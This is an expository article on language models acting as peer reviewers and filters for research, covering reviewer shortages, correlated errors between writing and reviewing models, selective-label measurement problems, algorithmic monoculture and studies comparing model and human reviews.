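# Language-model reviewers as filters for what people read

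## Language-model review and the choice of what people read

In peer review, outside experts examine new research before a journal or conference publishes it. They write down the problems they find and advise the editors to accept the manuscript, reject it or ask for changes. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues say its purposes include checking methods and claims, detecting error and misconduct, and judging how much the work matters. Peer review also influences what scientists read, because they can read only a small fraction of what their colleagues produce, and a paper in a well-known journal usually gets more readers than a rejected manuscript.

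Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do a version of this work. A model reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that reads a finding (a research paper, a mathematical proof or some other result) and returns criticisms, a score or a verdict. An author may treat this output as advice, and an editor may consider it alongside the reports of human reviewers. In some systems, though, the score determines whether a human expert reads the finding at all, so people can miss a good finding because its score was wrong.

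### Why reviewers are scarce

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 annual conference, AAAI-26 (AAAI, 2026). About 23,000 remained after compliance checks, nearly twice as many as the conference had reviewed the year before. To cope, the organisers enlarged the programme committee, the volunteers who review papers, to over 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size. Looking back for AAAI, the chairs said they had been worried when the number of abstracts passed 30,000, because at that scale one small problem could have become unmanageable.

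Other conferences have grown similarly. Submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Its chairs write in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people handle a paper, which makes decisions noisier. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). For the 2027 meeting it received about 60,000 submissions, if a post on the social network Mastodon by Hiemstra (2026) is right. At four reviews per paper, that would require 240,000 reviews.

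Part of the reviewer shortage predates chatbots. Reviewers mostly work unpaid, and the load is uneven. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which about 10% of reviewers did around half of all reviews. They also cite a study of five Elsevier journals, where reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work.

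Language models have increased the demand for peer review without adding human reviewers. Jay Maddock of Texas A&M University, in Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), observes that authors now draft and submit much faster with AI, while journals typically forbid their reviewers to use it. Conferences rely on authors to review each other's papers, so more papers normally bring more reviewers, but that link has weakened. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the list of reviewers, and its organisers say that conferences across machine learning attribute much of the recent rise in submissions to papers whose authors are not qualified to review.

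Some conferences and preprint servers have begun to limit submissions. ICLR now allows each author at most 20 papers, and allows new authors only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) describes how arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without peer review, has capped submissions at two a month. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that arXiv's decision has sharpened an argument about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality machine output. Some journals run out of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter in which a journal rejected a paper by Turner's group without review because it had received more submissions than it could handle.

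That last case matters for judging model reviewers fairly. A venue that turns away manuscripts because of a quota or a staff shortage does so regardless of what they contain. The realistic alternative to a model reading a manuscript may therefore be that nobody reads it, and even a mediocre model could do better than that.

### How a model reviewer works

In its simplest form, a model reviewer is a single request to a language model. The operator supplies the text and a scoring guide, often the same instructions that human reviewers get, and the model returns written criticisms and marks. Verma's team set up six OpenAI models this way. They gave each model manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, one at a time, with a prompt based on the reviewer guidelines of the society behind the conference. The model returned a review with marks from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including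 originality, impact and overall recommendation. A single mark is unreliable because a model can give different answers to the same request, so the team had the models produce three independent reviews of every manuscript.

More elaborate systems divide the reading into several passes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first converts the PDF into structured text so that the model can process equations and tables. The system then assesses the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages, each of which receives the output of the earlier ones. The model can run code to test calculations during the evaluations and correctness stages, and can search the web for earlier work during the significance stage. The system then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with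 the paper, and revises it.

A model reviewer does not have to produce a score. The operators of the system just described left scores out on purpose, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) also rules out ratings and recommendations. But a model that decides what people read must produce a score, or at least a yes or no. The operator can set a pass mark, or can rank the findings by score and send the highest to experts until the experts run out of time. With a ranking, whether experts read a finding depends partly on what else arrived that week.

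### Adviser, extra reviewer and filter

Model reviewers currently work in three roles. As an adviser, a model comments on a manuscript for its author, who can revise it before submission or ignore the comments. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, describes one such tool, offered to people preparing a paper for that conference. As an extra reviewer, a model writes a report that is added to the human ones. AAAI-26 piloted this, and the timetable in AISTATS's *Call for Papers*, for a 2027 conference on AI and statistics, includes an "AI review" that authors receive with the other reviews. As a filter, a model performs a review step whose result decides whether a human expert reads the finding.

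Suppose an epidemiologist writes a paper that uses an unusual but valid statistical method, and a model reviewer mistakenly labels the method invalid and scores the paper 3 out of 10. The effect of this mistake depends on how the model is used. If it is an adviser, the epidemiologist recognizes the mistake and submits the paper anyway. If it is an extra reviewer, two or three people read the paper alongside the mistaken criticism, and the epidemiologist may get a chance to answer it. If it is a filter with a pass mark of 6, nobody reads the paper.

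The other two roles can also do harm. An adviser can persuade a timid author to abandon a good paper, and an extra report can sway a tired committee. But in both cases a person who knows the subject has read the work and could have objected. Early rejection alone is not a filter in this sense either. At the 2027 AAAI conference, sufficiently negative reviews in the first phase lead to rejection without a reply from the paper's authors, but every paper has three reviewers in that phase (AAAI, 2026).

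Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, three of the largest scientific publishers, are testing AI for screening manuscripts. Maddock and his colleague Meg Patterson go further in their interview with Texas A&M Stories, proposing that AI alone review simpler kinds of study, such as one-off surveys and systematic literature reviews, for a companion journal or under a label, while human reviewers concentrate on complex work such as experiments. The type of study, not a score, would determine which papers go to AI alone. The effect would still be close to a filter's, since the model could reject a survey paper that no human had reviewed.

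### The two errors of a filter

A filter can let through a flawed finding or discard a sound or important one. These errors differ in how much harm they do, and even more in how likely anyone is to discover them.

If a flawed finding gets through the filter, the human experts who read it next may catch the flaw, as may later readers who try to build on the result. But an expert who knows that a paper has already passed a check may read it less carefully, or may spend the available time on its importance and assume it is correct. In that case, the filter has made the error harder to catch than it would have been with no filter. Even then, people can still find the error because they have the paper to read.

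When a filter rejects a good finding, no human expert reads it. The only record of the decision is a score and perhaps some criticisms, both produced by the model that made the mistake. Figures on the filter's performance do not help much either. Suppose a filter passes 20 findings out of 100, and experts judge 18 of those 20 to be good. The result would be the same whether the 80 rejected findings were all worthless or included 30 good ones. To find out, someone has to read at least some of the rejected findings, which takes up expert time that the filter was meant to save.

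Patterson's safeguard for the two-tier plan is to have people re-read a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and to record discrepancies and post-publication corrections. Corrections can reveal only flawed papers that the model accepted, because a rejected paper isn't published and so can't be corrected. The sample can also reveal good papers that the model rejected, provided that it includes rejected papers and is large enough to contain a good one even if good ones are rare.

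Human gatekeepers have the same problem. Editors reject many manuscripts after a quick look, and reviewers, who often disagree about the same paper, turn good work away. These mistakes do less harm because a rejected author can complain or try another journal, where an editor with different tastes will look at the paper. That second chance is worth less if both journals screen with the same model. And when a machine generates findings by the thousand, there may be no author to complain, and no one who knows that a particular finding existed.

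### Models that write and models that review

The concern is greater when a machine has also written the work. Machine-written papers already reach reviewers. For its 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS required that humans substantially write the final text. Under that rule it decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and to request evidence of substantial human engagement for another 123. Some systems, often called AI scientists, go through the whole cycle of writing and review unaided. Biswas and colleagues describe them as writing a paper, generating criticisms of it and revising the text in response, over and over.

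The model behind such a system and the model behind a filter may be closely related. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their training data, methods or design. The six OpenAI models in Verma's test, which range from GPT-4o to GPT-5, belong to one family. Verma describes one way members of a family could come to resemble each other. After training a model on text, developers tune it on human judgements about which of several answers is better, which builds the preferences of the company and its annotators into the model. Models from different families may also resemble each other, since developers draw on much of the same public text.

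The central worry about filters is that machine-written work will be reviewed by a model with the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. A shared blind spot is a kind of flaw or merit that several models, or the writing model and the reviewing model, all fail to detect. When a paper has gone through several rounds of self-criticism, the writing system has removed many of the flaws it can find, so those left are disproportionately flaws it cannot find. If the filter runs on a model from the same family, it may repeat a test that the paper has already passed, and the experts who rely on the filter will mistake the result for an independent check. Related models may also miss the same merits. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention the fear that models will reproduce the biases of their training data and so suppress innovative approaches. A writing model might produce an important result without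 marking it as important, and a related reviewing model might then give it a low score because it also fails to recognize the result's importance.

The family connection alone doesn't establish any of this. Finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding one, and a reviewing model may have tools, instructions or computing time that the writer lacked. Human experts who trained in one tradition also share blind spots. How serious the worry is depends on how often the writer's and reviewer's errors coincide, which researchers can measure in several ways.

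Some studies use planted flaws, which are errors that experimenters insert into a paper so that they know what a reviewer should find. The miss rate is the share of real flaws, planted or not, that a reviewer fails to report. A false alarm is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. A reviewer can easily lower its miss rate by reporting more flaws, but many of them may be false alarms. When nobody knows a paper's real flaws, researchers can still measure critique overlap, the share of criticisms that two reviews of the paper have in common. High overlap doesn't show that the criticisms are correct, because two reviewers may report the same imaginary flaw.

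Error correlation, the extent to which two reviewers make errors on the same items beyond what chance would produce, addresses the worry most directly. The measure has to account for chance because two very accurate models will agree on most items simply by both being right, and two poor ones will sometimes fail on the same item by accident. CAPA, which measures how similar two models' answers and mistakes are, makes a similar correction by removing the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. Two reviewers with equal miss rates can make a strong pair or a nearly useless one, depending on whether the second tends to catch what the first misses.

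## The arithmetic of filters that share errors

Suppose two model reviewers filter 1,000 findings, 300 of which contain a flaw, and human experts read only the findings that both reviewers accept. Each reviewer misses 20% of the flawed findings, so either one alone would let 60 through. The number of flawed findings that reach the experts depends on how often both reviewers miss the same flaw.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

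If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 60 flaws that the first one missed, and 12 flawed findings get through. If the reviewers are identical, the second catches nothing new and all 60 get through. If their errors are partly correlated, the number that get through is between 12 and 60.

Call the two miss rates m1 and m2, and score each reviewer 1 for a flaw it misses and 0 for a flaw it catches. The first reviewer's scores then have an average of m1 and a variance (a measure of spread) of m1(1 − m1). The covariance of the two reviewers' scores is the share of flaws that both miss, minus the share m1·m2 that both would miss by chance. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives the error correlation, r. Rearranged, this becomes:

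chance that both miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1) · m2(1 − m2))

With both miss rates at 0.2, the square root is 0.16. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a flawed finding is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. So 36 flawed findings get through, three times as many as with independent reviewers.

The second reviewer now misses 36 of the 60 flaws that the first one missed, so it catches only 40% of these, compared with 80% of flaws in general. The same calculation applies when the first reviewer is the model that wrote the paper, checking its own work. If the model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the filter's, the filter catches 40% of the flaws that survive the self-check, even though it would catch 80% in a test on ordinary papers.

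Correlation lets more flawed findings through, but it also makes the filter discard fewer of the 700 sound ones. If each reviewer raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound findings, two independent reviewers both raise one on 1%, so the filter discards 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%, or 133 findings. With a correlation of 0.5, the false alarms overlap more and the filter discards about 102. If the reviewers are identical, it discards 70.

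These effects depend on the rule for combining verdicts. If the filter rejects a finding only when both reviewers object, they swap places.

| Result of the filter | Independent | r = 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can reject: flawed findings let through | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| Either can reject: sound findings discarded | 133 | 102 | 70 |
| Both must reject: flawed findings let through | 108 | 84 | 60 |
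| Both must reject: sound findings discarded | 7 | 39 | 70 |

The table uses the same correlation for misses and false alarms, but the two can differ. Two models might both miss the same kind of statistical error but object to different things in sound papers. A filter that rejects a finding when either model does would then let through 36 flawed findings and discard 133 sound ones, the worse figure in both cases.

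The same r can also mean different things for different pairs of reviewers. If one reviewer misses 10% of flaws and the other 30%, the share that both miss is at most 10%, which caps r at about 0.51. For this pair, a correlation of 0.5 means that the weaker reviewer misses almost everything the stronger one misses. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws could miss entirely different ones, in which case nothing flawed would get through and r would be −0.25.

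### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

If every reviewer has a veto, adding reviewers soon makes the panel reject too many sound findings. Eight independent reviewers, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, would together reject 57% of them. A large panel therefore has to vote or average its marks, and such a panel is usually described by its effective number of independent reviewers.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n reviewers' errors all have the same variance v, and every pair has the same correlation r, their average has variance (v/n)·(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of k independent reviewers has variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives:

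effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 2.6, independent ones. As more reviewers with the same correlation are added, the effective number approaches 1/r, so it can never exceed about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for dependent estimates in general.

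*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, to panels of models that label or grade text. A large panel can be worth only a few independent votes. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes, the same as the eight reviewers above.

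The formula assumes equal variances and equal correlations, and either assumption can fail. For yes/no errors, equal variances in practice mean equal error rates, which a panel that mixes strong and weak models may not have. Equal correlations are doubtful when several panel members come from one model family. *SynthAVE* found higher correlations within families than between them, so a new prompt for a model already on the panel adds less than the average correlation suggests. Kohli checked the equal-correlation assumption with a second estimate, which uses the whole table of pairwise correlations instead of their average, and got nearly the same answer for that panel.

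The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) estimates that one panel of 32 models was worth about two votes when judged by yes/no errors. It was worth somewhat more when judged by how closely the models' spread of answers matched people's, and more still when judged by how varied the models' departures from the human answers were.

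The number of independent reviewers a panel is worth doesn't determine how many flaws get through, which is a more serious problem for a filter. Consider two panels of eight reviewers. In both, each reviewer has a 20% miss rate and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, so both panels are worth 2.6 independent reviewers. In the first panel, every reviewer always misses the same 21 of the 300 flaws and has a 14% chance of missing each of the others. In the second, every reviewer always catches the same 164 flaws and has a 44% chance of missing each of the remaining 136. If any reviewer can reject a finding, the first panel lets 21 flawed findings through and the second usually lets through none. If a finding passes when at least five of the eight accept it, the first lets through about 22 and the second about 33.

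Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) draw a similar lesson in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* from experiments with panels of model judges. They caution that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of items with known answers to help choose the voting rule.

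### Hard flaws and common causes

Two reviewers may miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard to find, even if the reviewers have nothing in common, such as shared training data. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that independently written versions will still tend to fail on the same inputs unless every input is equally hard.

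Their argument also applies to reviewers. Let d be the chance that a reviewer, drawn at random from some population, misses a particular flaw. Two reviewers drawn independently both miss that flaw with chance d². Averaged over all flaws, the chance that both miss is the average of d², which equals the square of the average d plus the variance of d. If some flaws are harder to catch than others, the variance is positive, and joint misses are more common than the square of the average d, which is the rate for independent errors.

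Differences in difficulty alone can produce the correlation of 0.5 in the worked example. Suppose 200 of the 300 flaws are so easy that no reviewer misses them, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of missing each of the other 100. On average, each reviewer then misses 60 flaws, or 20% of the total, and the other also misses 36 of those 60. These are the figures for r = 0.5, even though the two reviewers err independently on each flaw.

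To find a common cause, researchers have to compare the reviewers on flaws of similar difficulty. If 50 of the 100 hard flaws got past both reviewers in the example, rather than the 36 expected if their errors were independent, difficulty would not explain the excess. To test for this, Kohli grouped questions by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. Only a small part of the original correlation remained after the shuffling, so the models' errors had more in common than this measure of difficulty could explain. Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models, and found that adjusting for it barely changed the correlation among leading models' errors.

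Neither adjustment settles the matter, because difficulty depends on who is reviewing. Questions that divide human annotators are ambiguous to people, but models may all get a question wrong even when people find it clear. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, d depends on the population from which the reviewers come. A flaw that every current language model misses counts as a hard flaw if the population is those models alone, but as a shared blind spot of the models if the population also includes human experts who would spot it at once. The second population is the relevant one for a filter meant to stand in for human experts.

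The cause of the shared errors affects the remedy, although 36 flawed findings get through in either case. If a flaw is hard for every available reviewer to catch, switching models achieves little, and the operator needs a better method, such as running the paper's code. If two models miss a flaw because of training they share, a reviewer trained differently may catch it.

Filters that use different methods can in principle do better together than filters whose errors are independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) explains an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model in which teams must use different methods. The covariance between difficulty under the two methods then replaces the variance of d. This covariance can be negative if the flaws that are hard for one method are easy for the other, as might happen if one reviewer reads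 proofs and another reruns the data analysis. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to ways of finding faults, which are closer still to review.

Popov and Littlewood also warn that some kinds of testing make each program more reliable while making the programs more alike. A parallel case would be two reviewer models tuned on the same collection of known flaws. Both would improve, but the flaws they still missed would tend to be of kinds not in the collection.

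### What the passed findings cannot reveal

An operator can measure the filter's precision, the share of passed findings that are sound, from the experts' judgments of the findings they receive. In the example with r = 0.5, the filter passes 634 findings, of which 598 are sound and 36 are flawed. If the experts find every flaw, the operator learns that the precision is 94%.

Precision doesn't measure what the filter discards. Here it discarded 366 findings, 102 of them sound. That is about 15% of all the sound findings, but the operator can tell only that the share is between 0% and 38%. The operator can't calculate the miss rate either, because they can count the 36 flawed findings that got through but don't know that there were 300 in total.

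Lakkaraju and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from a group that the judges selected. The same difficulty arises at a venue such as the Agents4Science conference, where model reviewers' scores helped decide which papers human experts read.

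Their partial remedy, contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. The researchers take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because those outcomes are known, and check which of them an algorithm would have detained. A filter with a single pass mark doesn't allow this comparison. Even if the operator also ran a more lenient filter, the findings that both rejected would remain unread.

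*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single answer instead of a range. Among cases with the same recorded information, which outcomes are observed must be random, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. A strict pass mark breaks the second condition, because a finding that scores below it has no chance of reaching an expert.

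Comparing the two reviewers' verdicts doesn't show whether they share errors either. At r = 0.5 they disagree on 111 of the 1,000 findings, compared with 222 if they were independent. But independent reviewers with about half the error rates would agree just as often, so the operator can't tell shared mistakes from greater accuracy without knowing which findings are flawed.

Medical researchers call their version of the problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they seldom find out which patients with normal scans were ill. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that if the decision to verify depends only on the test result, the estimated share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased, but the estimated share of sick patients whom the test detects is biased. For a filter,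 the first corresponds to precision and the second to the share of sound findings that pass.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an example of the correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cases, and one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50, so the scan detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

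The correction requires some verified negatives, so experts must read some of the findings the filter discarded. De Groot and colleagues note that the method assumes verification depends only on the test result. An operator who re-reads papers because their authors complained would violate this assumption. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* recommends verifying a random sample and advises caution with statistical corrections.

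Estimates from a small sample are unstable. If the doctors in Cronin and Vickers' example had found disease in one of the 40 normal-scan patients instead of five, the corrected detection rate would have been 87%. In the filter example, experts who read 40 of the 366 discarded findings would find about 11 sound ones on average. From 11 in 40, they could conclude only that the filter had discarded between about 55 and 160 sound findings, though that would be enough to show that the loss was substantial. Exceptional findings are much harder to detect this way. If the discarded set held three of them, a random sample of 40 would contain none about 70% of the time.

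### When many venues use the same model

A rejected author gains less from trying a second journal if both journals use the same model, and the lower half of the table above shows how much less. Suppose two journals each screen with one reviewer that wrongly rejects 10% of sound papers. If the reviewers are independent, 7 of the 700 sound papers fail at both journals. If both journals use the same model and it repeats its verdicts, 70 do. Correlated errors across journals therefore shut out more sound papers, although they also give flawed papers fewer second chances. Within one filter where either reviewer can reject, correlation had the opposite effect on sound papers and let more of them through.

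Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many deciders rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can make decisions worse on average, not just for some unlucky individuals, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, the two hires are worse in total than if both firms had used their own evaluators.

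The reason is that if both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh first choice. Under the theorem's conditions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up. A more accurate algorithm can outweigh this advantage, but if it is only slightly more accurate, the firms may adopt it and end up worse off. Two venues that each send their highest-ranked papers to experts are in a similar position.

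The result depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. It always holds in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, sharing a ranking makes no difference if accuracy stays the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

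The losses may be modest. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. How large the loss can become in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model remains an open question.

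## How far model reviewers agree with human reviewers

Human reviewers often disagree about the same paper, so a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily reviewing badly. How well a model agrees with human reviewers has to be compared with how well they agree with each other.

### How well human reviewers agree

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS tested how far human reviewers agree with each other by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees disagreed on about 26% of the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

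These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers. Committees picking a quarter of the papers at random would reject about three-quarters of each other's choices, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. The correlation between their decisions was about one-third.

Individual reviewers also agree only weakly with each other. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) examined 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews each. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), which corresponds to about 0.15 between two single reviewers.

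Such a low figure also limits how closely any model can match reviewers' scores. If reviewers share only a sense of the paper's quality and the rest of each score is noise, a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of only √0.15, or about 0.39, with one reviewer's score, and about 0.5 with the average of two. A weak correlation with human scores is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of how good a model is.

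### Whether models raise the same criticisms

Early studies used models that are now obsolete. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's comments with human reviews of about 5,000 papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liang's team found a critique overlap of 30–39%, close to that between two humans. In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, Du and colleagues (2024) had experts mark deficient segments in human and model reviews, and found that the models' reviews had a larger share of them.

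Kim and colleagues combined both approaches with later models. They took 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviewers' reports, and the papers' authors had posted the manuscripts from before review. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed those manuscripts, and could open supplementary files, read code and search the web. Then 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from the human and model reviews.

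The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it had any significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A "fully positive" criticism is correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
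|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models' criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms were more important. GPT-5.2 beat that reviewer on fully positive criticisms by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models did not differ significantly from the reviewer.

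The set-up probably helped the models, though. They could raise at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap, but human reviewers would also have a higher average score if they had to leave out typos and minor queries. The models also had instructions to quote evidence for each point, which the human reviewers didn't have.

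The share of wrong criticisms matters most for a filter, because each one can lead it to reject a sound paper. Experts judged 14–18% of the models' criticisms incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the best human's. The most common complaint in the experts' written comments, found in 54 of them, was that a model's criticism didn't fit the norms of the field. For example, GPT-5.2 faulted a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and that nobody expects authors to share it. Another 37 comments were about models reporting that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described a calibration procedure that corrected it.

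Experts also credited models with work that people rarely do. In 28 comments, they praised a model for inspecting the submitted code. One expert admitted that they don't do this regularly because it would take too long.

The experts' ratings are uncertain. When two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so the experts would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28 out of 1. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and gave 0.82.

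### How much the criticisms overlap

To measure critique overlap, Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as a match if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 did the matching and agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs. The team adjusted the results for its matching errors.

One model raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human raised 25.8%. By this measure, a model agrees with a human reviewer about as often as another human does. Three models together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same complaint in only 46.3% of cases. Even among the fully positive human criticisms, the three models missed about two-fifths.

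Of the models' criticisms, 26% were raised by no human. Experts judged about 82% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that a human had also raised. The correct ones are the clearest benefit of using a model, but a study that scored models only on agreement with humans would count them as mistakes.

The models' reviews resembled each other much more than the humans' did. Of all possible pairs of criticisms from two models' reviews of a paper, 21% were the same, compared with about 3% for two humans. This sevenfold gap overstates the difference because model reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms each compared with about nine in human reviews. On average, each criticism in a model's review had 0.9 matches in another model's review, about three times the 0.3 or so for humans.

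The limit of five criticisms may explain some of what remains, since reviewers who can make only a few points tend to choose the most obvious. In a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same material, raising GPT-5.4's limit from 5 criticisms to 15 increased the share of the best human criticisms it also made from 27% to 42%, and another model found no loss of accuracy.

All 82 papers had passed peer review at selective journals, so the study shows how models criticise publishable work, but not how they treat the weak papers a filter is supposed to stop.

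### Whether scores match human decisions

A filter acts on scores, and a model that writes sensible criticisms can still give a misleading score. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. They chose 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted for talks (which ICLR calls orals), matched by topic.

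All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median score of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6. On the scale used, 6 means just good enough to accept. A filter with a pass mark of 6 would therefore let through at least half of the rejected papers if it used Gemini, but block at least half of them if it used GPT-5.4 or Claude.

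Human reviewers scored orals significantly higher than posters (medians of 6.5 and 5.33), but none of the models did. This would be a serious weakness in a filter meant to bring the best work to experts, though the comparison favored the human reviewers because the conference used their scores in making its decisions. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez caution that a paper's category reflects reviewers' judgments and limited space as well as its quality.

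The same circularity affects a comparison by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They studied 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated. Using the average human score, one could tell a random accepted paper from a random rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% using the average AI score. Most of these papers also probably had more human reviews than AI ones, since AI reviews made up only 21% of the total, and this would have made the human averages less noisy.

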